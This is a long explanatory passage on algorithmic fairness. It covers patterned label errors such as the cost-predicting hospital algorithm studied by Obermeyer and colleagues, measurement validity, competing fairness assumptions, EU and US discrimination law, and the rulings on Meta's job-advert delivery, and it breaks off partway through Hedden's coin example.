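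Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by origin. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices, as when managers who underrate group B fill in the employer's file. Technical bias comes from design constraints and from the way designers turn facts into data. For instance, an application form that accepts only full-time jobs leaves out part-time experience. Emergent bias appears only in use, for example when an employer applies a tool built for office jobs to warehouse jobs. Similarly, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) argue in *Algorithmic bias* that the same code for predicting student success could be unbiased at one university and biased at another. Testing it at the first would therefore not show that it is unbiased at the second.

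Birhane reports that critics find the term "algorithmic bias" so abstract that it makes racism or misogyny sound like an accidental technical fault. This objection applies less to a specification that names the group, the error and its origin than to one that only forbids bias.

### Labels that are wrong in a pattern

In the hiring example, the employer's file lists 400 people in group A and 200 in group B as suitable. Suppose the entries for group A are right, but 300 people in group B were suitable and the managers recorded only 200 of them. A new tool learns to copy the file perfectly.

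| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actually suitable | 400 | 300 |
| Recorded as suitable, and shortlisted | 400 | 200 |
| False negative rate, judged by the file | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate, judged by the facts | 0% | 33% |

Judged against the file, the tool makes no mistakes, so it satisfies both equalised odds and predictive parity. But it still rejects a third of the suitable people in group B. Neither a more capable model nor more records from the same managers would fix this.

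Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain such failures with ideas from the social sciences. They would call suitability a construct, an abstraction that people can't observe directly and must infer from things they can observe, using assumptions about how the two are connected. Even for something as simple as height, a measurement equals the true value plus an error. The errors of a good ruler are as likely to be positive as negative, so they cancel out over many measurements. The errors in heights on dating websites, like those in the managers' file, don't cancel out. Both sexes exaggerate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so an average of a million profiles would still overstate the difference between men and women.

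A label can also be misleading when every entry behind it is correct. Jacobs and Wallach describe the UK's Universal Credit system, which calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding the wages received in a one-month window. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefit as a result. The payment records were correct, but the calculation always treated the wages in one window as one month's pay, which hurt people with irregular pay dates most. Fazelpour and Danks give a subtler example, in which a university defines success as good first-year grades. If minority students face extra difficulties in their first year, predicting success by this definition may disadvantage them more than predicting second-year grades would.

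Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking a measure's reliability and its validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when repeated. One unreliable model of teacher effectiveness gave a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A reliable measure can still be wrong, as when managers overlook the same 100 people every time. Validity concerns whether the measure is right, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The right-hand column applies each aspect to the managers' file.

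| Aspect of validity | Question about the employer's file |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the entries look plausible to someone who knows the job? |
| Content | Does "suitable" cover everything the job needs, and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Do the entries agree with an established measure, such as a work sample? |
| Discriminant | Do they also track something irrelevant, such as accent? |
| Predictive | Do they predict later facts that the managers did not use, such as output after a year? |
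| Hypothesis | Do they fit what researchers already know, for example that relevant training helps? |
| Consequential | What happens to applicants and to the firm if the employer relies on them? |

Measures can pass the third check because they share the same flaw. Several scores for the risk of reoffending might agree closely because they all rely on arrest records, which leave out undetected crimes and include wrongful arrests. Jacobs and Wallach also stress that validity is a matter of degree, so a specification that requires a "valid label" must state what evidence is enough. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies their framework to language models that developers use to judge other systems' outputs, where a model takes the place of the manager.

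### A health-care algorithm that predicted costs

The best-known case of a patterned label error comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that selects patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Hospitals want to give this care to the patients with the greatest health needs, but the tool predicts each patient's costs for the coming year. It does not use race as an input.

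Obermeyer and colleagues had the tool's inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers rarely get. Their sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

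The tool did well when judged by costs but not when judged by health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

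Both results can hold because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and childcare. They also cite evidence that Black patients have less trust in the health care system and that doctors perceive them differently. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated Black patients' needs.

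To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured health only by chronic conditions, and no hospital has to adopt its rule, so the result is better evidence of the size of the error than of what a corrected tool would do.

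In a second experiment, Obermeyer and colleagues tested the label directly. They trained three new models in the same way, again without race, changing only what each one predicted. They then compared the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
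|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but meant finding fewer of the most expensive patients. Doctors' judgement had corrected much less of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

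The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. With the same predictors and training process, a new label that combined health with cost cut that excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

Obermeyer and colleagues call costs a reasonable choice of label, since the programme was partly meant to save money. The tool was close to unbiased as a forecast of spending, but hospitals used it to measure health needs, and for that purpose it was biased. The replacement label, a count of diagnoses, may still understate Black patients' illness if they saw doctors less often, because a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. The hospitals also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, but none of these labels measures benefit.

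### Two assumptions about what lies behind the data

In the hospital study, researchers could compare costs with health records. Often there is no second record, and a builder has to assume something about the people the data describes. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) describes a decision as a mapping between three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities that ought to determine the decision, such as an applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains measurements, such as answers to a questionnaire about perseverance, and the decision space contains the outcomes. Nobody can observe the construct space, so every guarantee of fairness depends on an assumption about it.

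Friedler and colleagues found two such assumptions, often unstated, in the research literature. The first, called "what you see is what you get," is that people who are close in the measurements are about equally close in reality. It supports treating similar individuals similarly, because a builder can then trust the measured distance between Anna and Ben. It likewise supports testing error rates against the recorded labels.

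The second is "we're all equal", which means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities. If so, any large gap between the groups' measurements must come from the measurement process. This supports equal selection rates, since groups with similar qualities should receive similar decisions.

Each kind of test gives the wrong result when the other's assumption holds. If one group really is better qualified on average, equal selection rates mean rejecting some of its members in favour of less qualified people. If the measurements exaggerate a gap, a rule that treats people according to their measurements carries the exaggeration into the decisions. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) adds that the two assumptions cannot both be true when the data show a gap between the groups. They can both be false, however, as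 in the hiring example.

| | Suitable people in group A | Suitable people in group B |
|---|---|---|
| If the file shows people as they are | 400 | 200 |
| If the groups are alike | 400 | 400 |
| In fact | 400 | 300 |

An employer who trusts the file overlooks 100 suitable people in group B, while one who assumes equality expects 100 more than there are. Friedler and colleagues accept that distorted measurements can add to a real difference. They observe that people who suspect distortion often assume equality anyway, because they know so little about the construct space.

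*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a third position, that people are equal in potential and that any differences between groups at the time of the decision come from unfair treatment earlier in life, or "life bias". Suppose that with equal schooling group B would also have had 400 suitable people. Unequal schooling reduced that to 300 before anyone applied, and the managers then recorded only 200 of them as suitable in the file. Correcting the file recovers only the 100 people the managers misrecorded.

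Friedler and colleagues also allow a reading of "we're all equal" that makes no factual claim. For example, a university may accept that applicants from different social classes are unequally prepared, but decide to disregard differences that come from their circumstances. The essay in The Gradient objects that people don't think this way. A bank manager who cares about inequality does not lend according to how solvent customers would have been if class did not exist. The objection seems right about measurement, because the manager has made no error about who can repay. The manager is deciding who should get credit, and presenting that decision as a correction to the data hides it.

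### Measures that preserve existing inequality

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, sort fairness measures by how they handle existing inequality. A measure is bias-preserving if any tool that reproduces its labels without error must pass it. Equalised odds and predictive parity are bias-preserving, which is why the tool that copied the managers' file satisfied both. Such a tool can fail a bias-transforming measure like demographic parity.

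According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New approach needed to address bias in machine learning and AI systems*, Wachter and colleagues believe that the usual ways of measuring bias clash with the fundamental aims of EU non-discrimination law. They read the law as aiming to reduce the disadvantages that groups actually face (substantive equality), not only to apply the same rule to everyone. A company that tests only with bias-preserving measures could pass every audit while repeating the pattern in its old decisions.

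The health-care case complicates this division. Obermeyer and colleagues exposed the problem by checking the tool's scores against health instead of cost, which is a form of calibration and so a bias-preserving measure. An auditor testing for demographic parity would have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients, because they made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those it automatically identified. That share was low only relative to how sick the patients were, although Jacobs and Wallach treat it as a warning sign.

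The hiring example works the same way. The tool that copies the file satisfies equalised odds when its outputs are compared with the file, but not when they are compared with the facts, where its false negative rates are 0% and 33%. Whether a measure preserves bias therefore depends on which label the auditor uses. Wachter and colleagues can fairly reply that auditors usually have only the label the developer used, and that a bias-preserving measure will never reveal what is wrong with that label.

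Another objection is that some inequalities in the labels are facts to which a decision should respond, such as a disease that is more common in one group. In the hospital's records, 22% of Black patients and 8% of White patients had uncomplicated diabetes, and flagging both groups equally often would not address the causes of that difference. Bias-transforming measures make more sense when the decision can reduce the inequality, as offering a training place or a job might. Choosing such a measure then depends on whether a gap between groups is unfair in itself, which the accuracy of the labels does not settle.

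### Building without a trustworthy standard

A builder who doubts the label can first look for a better one. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) suggests collecting it for a smaller group if collecting it for everyone would be too expensive. The employer could draw 200 names at random from the 800 people in group B who are recorded as unsuitable, and give them a work-sample test that assessors mark without seeing the file. If 25 do well enough, the managers probably overlooked about 100 of the 800. The same check on group A would show whether the managers overlooked people there too.

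If even a small sample is impossible, the builder can work out how wrong the labels would have to be to change the result. The original screening tool rejected 25% of the people recorded as suitable in each group, and shortlisted 100 people from group B who were recorded as unsuitable. Any suitable people whom the managers overlooked might all be among those 100, or all among the people the tool rejected. If everyone recorded as suitable really is suitable, these two extremes give the following limits.

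| Suitable people overlooked in group B | Lowest possible false negative rate | Highest possible false negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 23% | 32% |
| 50 | 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 17% | 50% |

If the managers overlooked 20 people in group B and nobody in group A, the groups' false negative rates differ by at most seven percentage points. If they overlooked 100 in group B, the tool might find suitable people more often in group B than in group A, or it might miss half of those in group B. A specification could require the tool to pass across a stated range of label errors.

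A doubtful label also changes which inputs a model should have. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding an input can make a model worse, although engineers usually assume that extra information can't hurt. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenders, so that person has probably committed fewer crimes. But if neighbourhood is an input, a model trained to predict arrests will rate that person as riskier, because another arrest is more likely there. If neighbourhood otherwise has little to do with offending, adding it improves predictions of arrests and worsens predictions of crime. They generally advise leaving out an input if, among people who are alike on the other inputs, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

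The builder can calculate the first of those correlations but usually has to guess the second. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried a range of guesses on 25,918 felony cases from one American county, simulating the crimes that nobody could observe. Leaving out neighbourhood helped under some assumptions and hurt under others. In their health-care example, they used synthetic records modelled on the hospital data to train two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and the other with only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more high-need patients at every programme size and enrolled more Black patients, even though its label was still cost.

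None of these methods helps when people disagree about what the label should mean. If one manager thinks a suitable accountant is someone who makes few errors and another thinks it is someone who brings in clients, a work sample cannot show which is right. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people should debate such disagreements openly as questions of value, because mathematical language shuts out many of the people affected. The employer can at least describe the tool more narrowly, as predicting how its managers would rate an applicant. That description may be accurate, but a rejected applicant can still ask why those ratings should decide who gets an interview.

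## Discrimination as a legal judgement that no single measure settles

When a rejected applicant sues, many lawyers hold that discrimination is a finding the court makes about that particular decision after hearing both sides, and that numbers such as error rates are only evidence for it. A gap in selection rates may be lawful if a firm's jobs need the quality it tested for, and the same gap may be unlawful at a firm whose jobs don't. EU legislators deliberately left the test open so that courts could apply it to very different practices and countries. With a fixed permitted gap, companies would also know exactly how much disadvantage they could cause without having to explain it.

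### The elements of an EU claim

A claimant in the EU must first link the treatment to a protected ground. If the decision explicitly uses that ground, the discrimination is usually direct, whatever the motive. *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) describes a Finnish lender whose scoring system used gender, language, age and place of residence. After the lender refused credit to a customer, Finland's non-discrimination tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds.

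EU law treats some proxies as the protected ground itself. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that this was direct sex discrimination, even though no man had applied for the job, because pregnancy is inseparably linked to sex. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender asked customers born outside the EU for extra proof of identity. The Court found no direct discrimination because it did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin.

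Weerts and colleagues find it unclear which other proxies the Court would treat like pregnancy. They discuss a CV-screening tool, under development at Amazon in 2017, that marked down applicants who had attended an all-women's college. A court could treat attendance as a neutral criterion, which would make this indirect discrimination, or as equivalent to sex, which would make it direct. The классification matters because the law allows only a few narrow exceptions for direct discrimination, whereas an employer can defend indirect discrimination with a good enough reason.

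The claim must also fall within a field that EU law covers. In employment, the directives prohibit discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. In goods and services, they prohibit it only for racial or ethnic origin and sex. The directives therefore cover a hiring tool that marks people down for being over 60 but not a credit model that does the same, though national law may forbid the credit model from doing so. They don't cover disadvantage based on income in either field.

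The law protects people less well against discrimination on a combination of grounds. In *Parris* (2016), the Court held that a claimant who could not prove discrimination based on age or sexual orientation separately could not prove it by combining them. A black woman rejected by a tool that accepted only black men and white women could therefore lose her case if the court looked only at the totals for each ground.

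The next element is the comparator, the group with which the affected people are compared. The choice of comparator can greatly change the measured disparity. Suppose an employer bans visible religious clothing, and 20 of its 400 religious employees wear such clothing. If a court compares religious with non-religious staff, the ban affects 5% of the first group and nobody in the second. If it compares people whose religion requires the clothing with everyone else, the ban affects 100% of the first group. Weerts and colleagues report that critics faulted the Court for not treating such bans as direct discrimination in its headscarf cases. A former Advocate General, one of the Court's legal advisers, called the apparent neutrality of such bans false.

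For indirect discrimination, the claimant must then show that a neutral rule puts the group at a "particular disadvantage", a threshold no statute quantifies. The Court introduced the doctrine in *Bilka* (1986), a case about a German department store that excluded part-time staff from its pension scheme. Far more women than men worked part-time. In *Kalliri* (2017), a case about the Greek police's height rule, the Court held that it was enough to show that the rule disadvantaged far more women than men.

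*Seymour-Smith* (1999) is one of the few cases with usable figures. British workers needed two years' service to claim compensation for unfair dismissal, and 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this requirement. The Court thought the women's share did not look considerably smaller. It was 0.89 times the men's share, so the rule would also pass the four-fifths test. But the rule excluded 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women, so women were about 1.4 times as likely to be excluded.

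The Court's advisers also consider which group already has the advantage. In *YS v NK* (2020), a government cut high-value company pensions, most of which belonged to men. The Advocate General doubted that this put men at a particular disadvantage, because they held most of these pensions as a result of existing inequality in their favour. A symmetrical measure would show the same gap whichever sex had lost.

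### Justification and the burden of proof

An employer can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its aim is legitimate and its means are appropriate and necessary. The store in *Bilka* wanted fewer part-timers because they tended to refuse work on late afternoons and Saturdays. The Court left the German courts to decide whether excluding part-timers from the pension scheme met a real business need. In *Kalliri*, it accepted that police officers may need to be physically fit, but observed that the force could test fitness directly.

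The obvious way for an employer to defend a machine learning tool is to show that it is accurate, and some legal scholars expect this defence to succeed in most cases. Weerts and colleagues object that accuracy measured on the employer's own data is poor evidence when the labels are wrong, since the tool that copied the managers' flawed file would score 100%.

Means are not necessary if a less discriminatory alternative would achieve the same aim. The Dutch tax authority used Dutch citizenship as a risk factor when looking for fraud in childcare benefit claims. But eligibility also depended on lawful residence. The Dutch data protection authority pointed out that the tax authority could have asked whether an applicant was either Dutch or lawfully resident, which would have had less potential to discriminate.

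Once the evidence raises a presumption of discrimination, the other side must disprove it, so the claimant does not have to prove every element. Statistics can raise the presumption but aren't required, and secrecy can help raise it. In *Danfoss*, a 1989 case against the Danish employers' association, the Court held that if women earn less on average under an opaque pay system, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate.

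A Dutch student's complaint went through both stages. She told the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that her university's exam software often failed to recognise her face because of her dark skin. In 2022 the Institute found that her experience, together with research on other face recognition systems, was enough to shift the burden of proof to the university. The university then produced records of how the software had worked for her and for other students, and in 2023 the Institute accepted that these rebutted the presumption of discrimination. The research on other systems was still about as strong, but the university's records were better evidence about this one.

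### Equality before the law and non-discrimination

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers equal treatment and non-discrimination in separate articles. Under Article 20, everyone is equal before the law. The Court of Justice takes this to mean that authorities must treat comparable situations alike and different situations differently, unless they can objectively justify doing otherwise. A claimant under Article 20 doesn't have to show that the treatment was based on a protected ground.

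Article 21 prohibits discrimination on an open-ended list of grounds. The list is much longer than the directives' and includes language, property, social origin and genetic features.

The difference between Articles 20 and 21 would matter to a small firm if an inspection tool overestimated its risk. Firm size is unlikely to count as a ground of discrimination even under Article 21. Under Article 20, the firm could argue that its situation is comparable to that of a larger firm with the same record, and the inspectorate would have to explain why it treated them differently. The Charter binds national authorities only when they are implementing EU law, but the Court has allowed individuals to rely on Article 21 in disputes with private employers.

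### Why the test resists automation

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that turning these elements into an automated checklist is probably impossible in Europe. A program that tested for discrimination would need rules for deciding which groups to compare, how large a disparity is too large, how serious the harm is and which evidence to admit. EU judges decide each of these case by case, partly on normative or political grounds. They also consider whether the disparity reflects a systemic injustice in the country concerned. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and regard its flexibility as deliberate and useful.

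A developer who writes a threshold into code therefore interprets the law and also makes a decision that belongs to a judge, before anyone knows the facts of the case.

Wachter and colleagues are equally worried about leaving things as they are. Courts have relied heavily on intuition because the rules they reviewed, such as a minimum height, were suspicious on their face. Someone insulted at an interview has reason to suspect discrimination, but nothing alerts a person who never sees an advert, and an algorithm may disadvantage groups that nobody would think to compare. Without an agreed form of evidence, companies can also pick whichever fairness measure makes their system look best.

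### Conditional demographic disparity

They propose standardising the evidence and leaving the verdict to judges. Their measure, conditional demographic disparity, builds on a comparison they call the Court's "gold standard". The measure shows whether, among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, a protected group makes up a larger share of those who lose out than of those who benefit.

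Let *R* be that respect, such as the post for which someone applied. Using the earlier notation, the disparity for group *b* among people with *R* = *r* is

*DD*(*r*) = *P*(*A* = *b* | *Ŷ* = 0, *R* = *r*) − *P*(*A* = *b* | *Ŷ* = 1, *R* = *r*).

The first term is the group's share of rejections and the second is its share of acceptances. A common summary is the average of *DD*(*r*) over all values of *r*, weighted by the number of applicants at each value.

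Suppose the hiring tool's 2,000 applicants had applied for two posts, with 1,000 applicants for each.

| | Accountant | Clerk | Both posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted, group A | 325 | 50 | 375 |
| Shortlisted, group B | 175 | 75 | 250 |
| Rejected, group A | 275 | 350 | 625 |
| Rejected, group B | 225 | 525 | 750 |
| Group B's share of rejections | 45% | 60% | 54.5% |
| Group B's share of the shortlist | 35% | 60% | 40% |
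| Disparity, in percentage points | 10 | 0 | 14.5 |

The disparity is 14.5 points overall and five points when conditioned on the post, which is the average of 10 for accountants and 0 for clerks. Much of the overall disparity arose because more people in group B applied to be clerks, a post for which the tool shortlists few people. The remaining disparity comes entirely from the accountant post, so a judge would learn more from the separate columns than from the average.

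The measure has no built-in pass mark, and a fixed one would work badly because, like the subgroup test of Kearns and colleagues, the measure can give a small figure even when a tool excludes a small minority entirely. If a tool shortlists 500 of 1,000 applicants but none of the ten from a minority, that minority makes up 2% of the rejected applicants and 0% of the shortlisted ones, so the disparity is only two percentage points.

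Someone must also choose *R*. Conditioning on the post treats the applicants' choice as legitimate, as Berkeley's defenders did. An employer might also pick a condition that hides the disparity, as the professional certificate could. Wachter and colleagues can reply that the measure at least lets a court see this choice and reject it.

### The reply that people still need thresholds

Weerts and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the legal side. Courts reason about a case as a whole, the meaning of legal terms changes, and non-discrimination law has several purposes, including sharing out opportunities, protecting dignity and accommodating different ways of life. The law is therefore not the decision tree of main rules and exceptions that people often imagine, which a programmer could encode. Weerts and colleagues advise practitioners to ask why a particular distribution of benefits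 and burdens is right in its setting, and who should bear the burden of inequality, before asking what value a fairness measure should have.

Optimising a measure that records only the gap between two groups can go wrong, because the measure doesn't distinguish between extending benefits to the worse-off group and taking them away from the better-off group. Some methods for making models fair do the second, as when an engineer drops a quarter of group A's shortlist at random. In *Cresco* (2019), the EU Court of Justice considered an Austrian law that gave extra holiday rights on Good Friday only to members of certain churches. It held that an employer had to extend the benefit to other workers and could not restore equality by withdrawing it.

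This leaves engineers without a rule for when to stop testing. A company that updates hundreds of models each month cannot ask a judge about every version, and a judge with no benchmark may treat similar disparities differently in different cases. Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that flexibility can turn into "runaway subjectivity", which helps would-be discriminators.

Some parts of the law can be turned into checks. *Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a Dutch practical guide, classifies an algorithm as directly discriminatory if a variable, category or selection tool explicitly refers to a protected group. Unless a statutory exception applies, this amounts to the blindness test, which would miss a proxy like pregnancy. Indirect discrimination is harder to turn into a check. *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report from Eindhoven University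 of Technology, defines a protected characteristic in a way that allows for objective justification, and selection rates don't show whether a difference is justified.

The two sides are compatible if exceeding a threshold triggers an investigation but does not decide its result. An employer could require a written justification and a search for alternatives whenever the disparity for any post exceeded five points, with a separate check for small groups. The accountant post would then be reviewed. A tool could still discriminate below the threshold or be lawful above it, but the engineers would know when they had to involve a lawyer.

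### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American courts have long used statistics more than European courts have. US law also has two main forms of discrimination, similar but not identical to the European pair. One of them, disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Weerts and colleagues stress that it requires discriminatory intent, whereas direct discrimination in the EU does not.

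Disparate impact covers neutral practices that fall more heavily on a protected group. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), about a power company that required a high school diploma or test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more black workers than white ones, and the company had not shown that they measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, in 1991. A case has three steps:

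1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, usually with statistics such as those behind the four-fifths rule.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less impact.

The third step suits machine learning because engineers can often train many models that perform about equally well. The original hiring tool shortlists 625 people, 450 of whom are suitable. Suppose a retrained version also shortlists 625 people, 450 of them suitable, but takes 290 of the 625 from group B. The ratio of selection rates rises from 0.67 to 0.87. An employer who knew of this version and kept the old one would struggle to defend the choice.

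In the United States the claimant has to find the better model, which is hard without access to the data. In the EU the employer has to show that its means were necessary, so it has more reason to look for alternatives before anyone sues.

### American enforcement since April 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order instructs agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Its main argument is that the doctrine pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits, and so conflicts with treating people as individuals.

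The agencies followed. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its lending rules. In December the Justice Department repealed its regulations against practices with discriminatory effects in federally funded programmes.

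Workers and applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, because a president cannot repeal Title VII by executive order. The best-known such case about AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed him to seek other applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

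The employer can also defend against the age claim more easily. Under the federal age discrimination statute, it must show only a reasonable factor other than age, not business necessity. A screening tool might therefore be lawful with a given gap between age groups but unlawful with the same gap between races.

States can also pass their own laws. Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which it defined to include unlawful treatment and unlawful impact. It set no numerical limit on disparities. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and debated replacing the duty of care with narrower duties to notify people and explain decisions, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to a company's current obligations.

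### Facebook's job adverts

Both legal systems have dealt with Facebook, whose owner, Meta, uses an algorithm to decide which users see each advert. The campaign organisation Global Witness placed adverts for real jobs in six countries and recorded who saw them. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* gives combined figures for mechanics and preschool teachers, and Ekklesia reported two results from the Netherlands. The last column below assumes that equal numbers of men and women could have seen each advert.

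| Job advertised | Where | Who saw the advert | Other sex's chance of seeing it, as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | Six countries | 90.9% men | 0.10 |
| Preschool teacher | Six countries | 78.6% women | 0.27 |
| Receptionist | Netherlands | 97% women | 0.03 |
| Chef | Netherlands | 79% men | 0.27 |

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in how it showed job adverts. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the claimants' law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, summarises the reasoning. The Institute classed showing the adverts as a service, which brought it within Dutch equal treatment law. Global Witness's research raised a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty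 to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract any it finds.

The Institute had expected similar vigilance from the dating app Breeze in 2023. It decided that Breeze had good reason to suspect that its algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned users, and therefore had to prevent this (de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*).

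On 10 October 2025, France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's job adverts. It recommended corrective measures and gave Meta three months to report on them, according to NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options. The Dutch decision isn't binding either, but a court would have to consider it if the case went further, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

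Meta publicly defended itself in a 2023 statement, which Dotto quotes, by saying that it did not allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender. This does not address Global Witness's complaint, which was about what Meta's algorithm did after an advertiser had chosen an audience. In reply to an earlier British complaint by Global Witness, a Facebook spokesperson said that the system tries to show people the adverts that will interest them most. This is closer to a justification, because if fewer women click on adverts for mechanics, showing them fewer such adverts may serve both users and advertisers.

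Conditional demographic disparity would probably make this defence look stronger, because an auditor who compared only men and women with similar histories of clicking on job adverts might find a much smaller gap. But people can click only on adverts they have seen, so their click histories partly reflect which adverts the algorithm showed them earlier. A court that accepted click history as a legitimate condition would excuse some of the disparity it was supposed to examine.

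It is also debatable whether the discrimination was indirect. According to Dotto, the Dutch Institute recorded that Meta acknowledged gender can be one of the algorithm's data points. Under the Dutch guide, explicitly using gender is direct discrimination, which Meta could not defend by pointing to users' interests. Global Witness's experiment measured only who saw the adverts, so it couldn't show how much of the gap came from the algorithm's use of gender.

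An American claimant would first have to show that Title VII applies to Meta, even though Meta is not the employer offering the job. She would face much the same dispute as Mobley over who counts as an employer's agent. To prove disparate treatment, she would need evidence that Meta intended to treat women differently, and its deliberate use of gender as an input might be enough. If she claimed disparate impact, the parties would mostly argue about business necessity and alternatives, because the ratios in the table are far below four-fifths.

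Meta already operates an alternative in the United States. The Justice Department sued it over housing adverts in 2022, and Meta built the Variance Reduction System as part of the settlement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* explains that the system compares the people who have seen an advert with those eligible to see it, and adjusts Meta's bids for advertising space when the two groups differ. If too many men have seen a job advert, it slows delivery to men or speeds up delivery to women. Meta extended the system from housing to employment and credit. Its existence would help a claimant in either legal system, since Meta would have to explain why European users could not have it too.

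The settlement also relied on numerical thresholds of the kind that EU law avoids. By the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the difference in sex composition between the eligible and actual audiences to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing adverts. For estimated race or ethnicity, it had to meet the same limit for 81% of them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the terms allow Meta to meet such targets by showing adverts to fewer people overall. Under the reasoning in *Cresco*, a European court might reject that remedy.

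## Is a gap between groups unfair in itself, or only a sign of unfairness?

When a tool selects one group less often than another, a European court asks the employer to explain the gap. An engineer who trains a model to satisfy demographic parity or equalised odds removes the gap without first finding out why it exists. That makes sense if unequal rates are unfair in themselves. If they are only a sign of possible unfairness, removing them could make a fair system worse.

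### Coins in two rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the best-known argument that gaps are not unfair in themselves. He looks for a predictor that is plainly fair to people whatever their group, then checks which fairness measures it violates. If a fair predictor can violate a measure, fairness does not require satisfying it.

In his example, everyone receives a coin at random. Some coins are more likely than others to land heads, and each coin's label gives its true chance of doing so. The people then go at random into two rooms. The predictor uses the number on each person's label as a score, and predicts heads if it is above 50%. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could be expected to do as well. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as the chances on their labels.

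| Room and label | People | Heads | Tails | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 75% | 12 | 9 | 3 | Heads |
| A, 12.5% | 8 | 1 | 7 | Tails |
| B, 60% | 10 | 6 | 4 | Heads |
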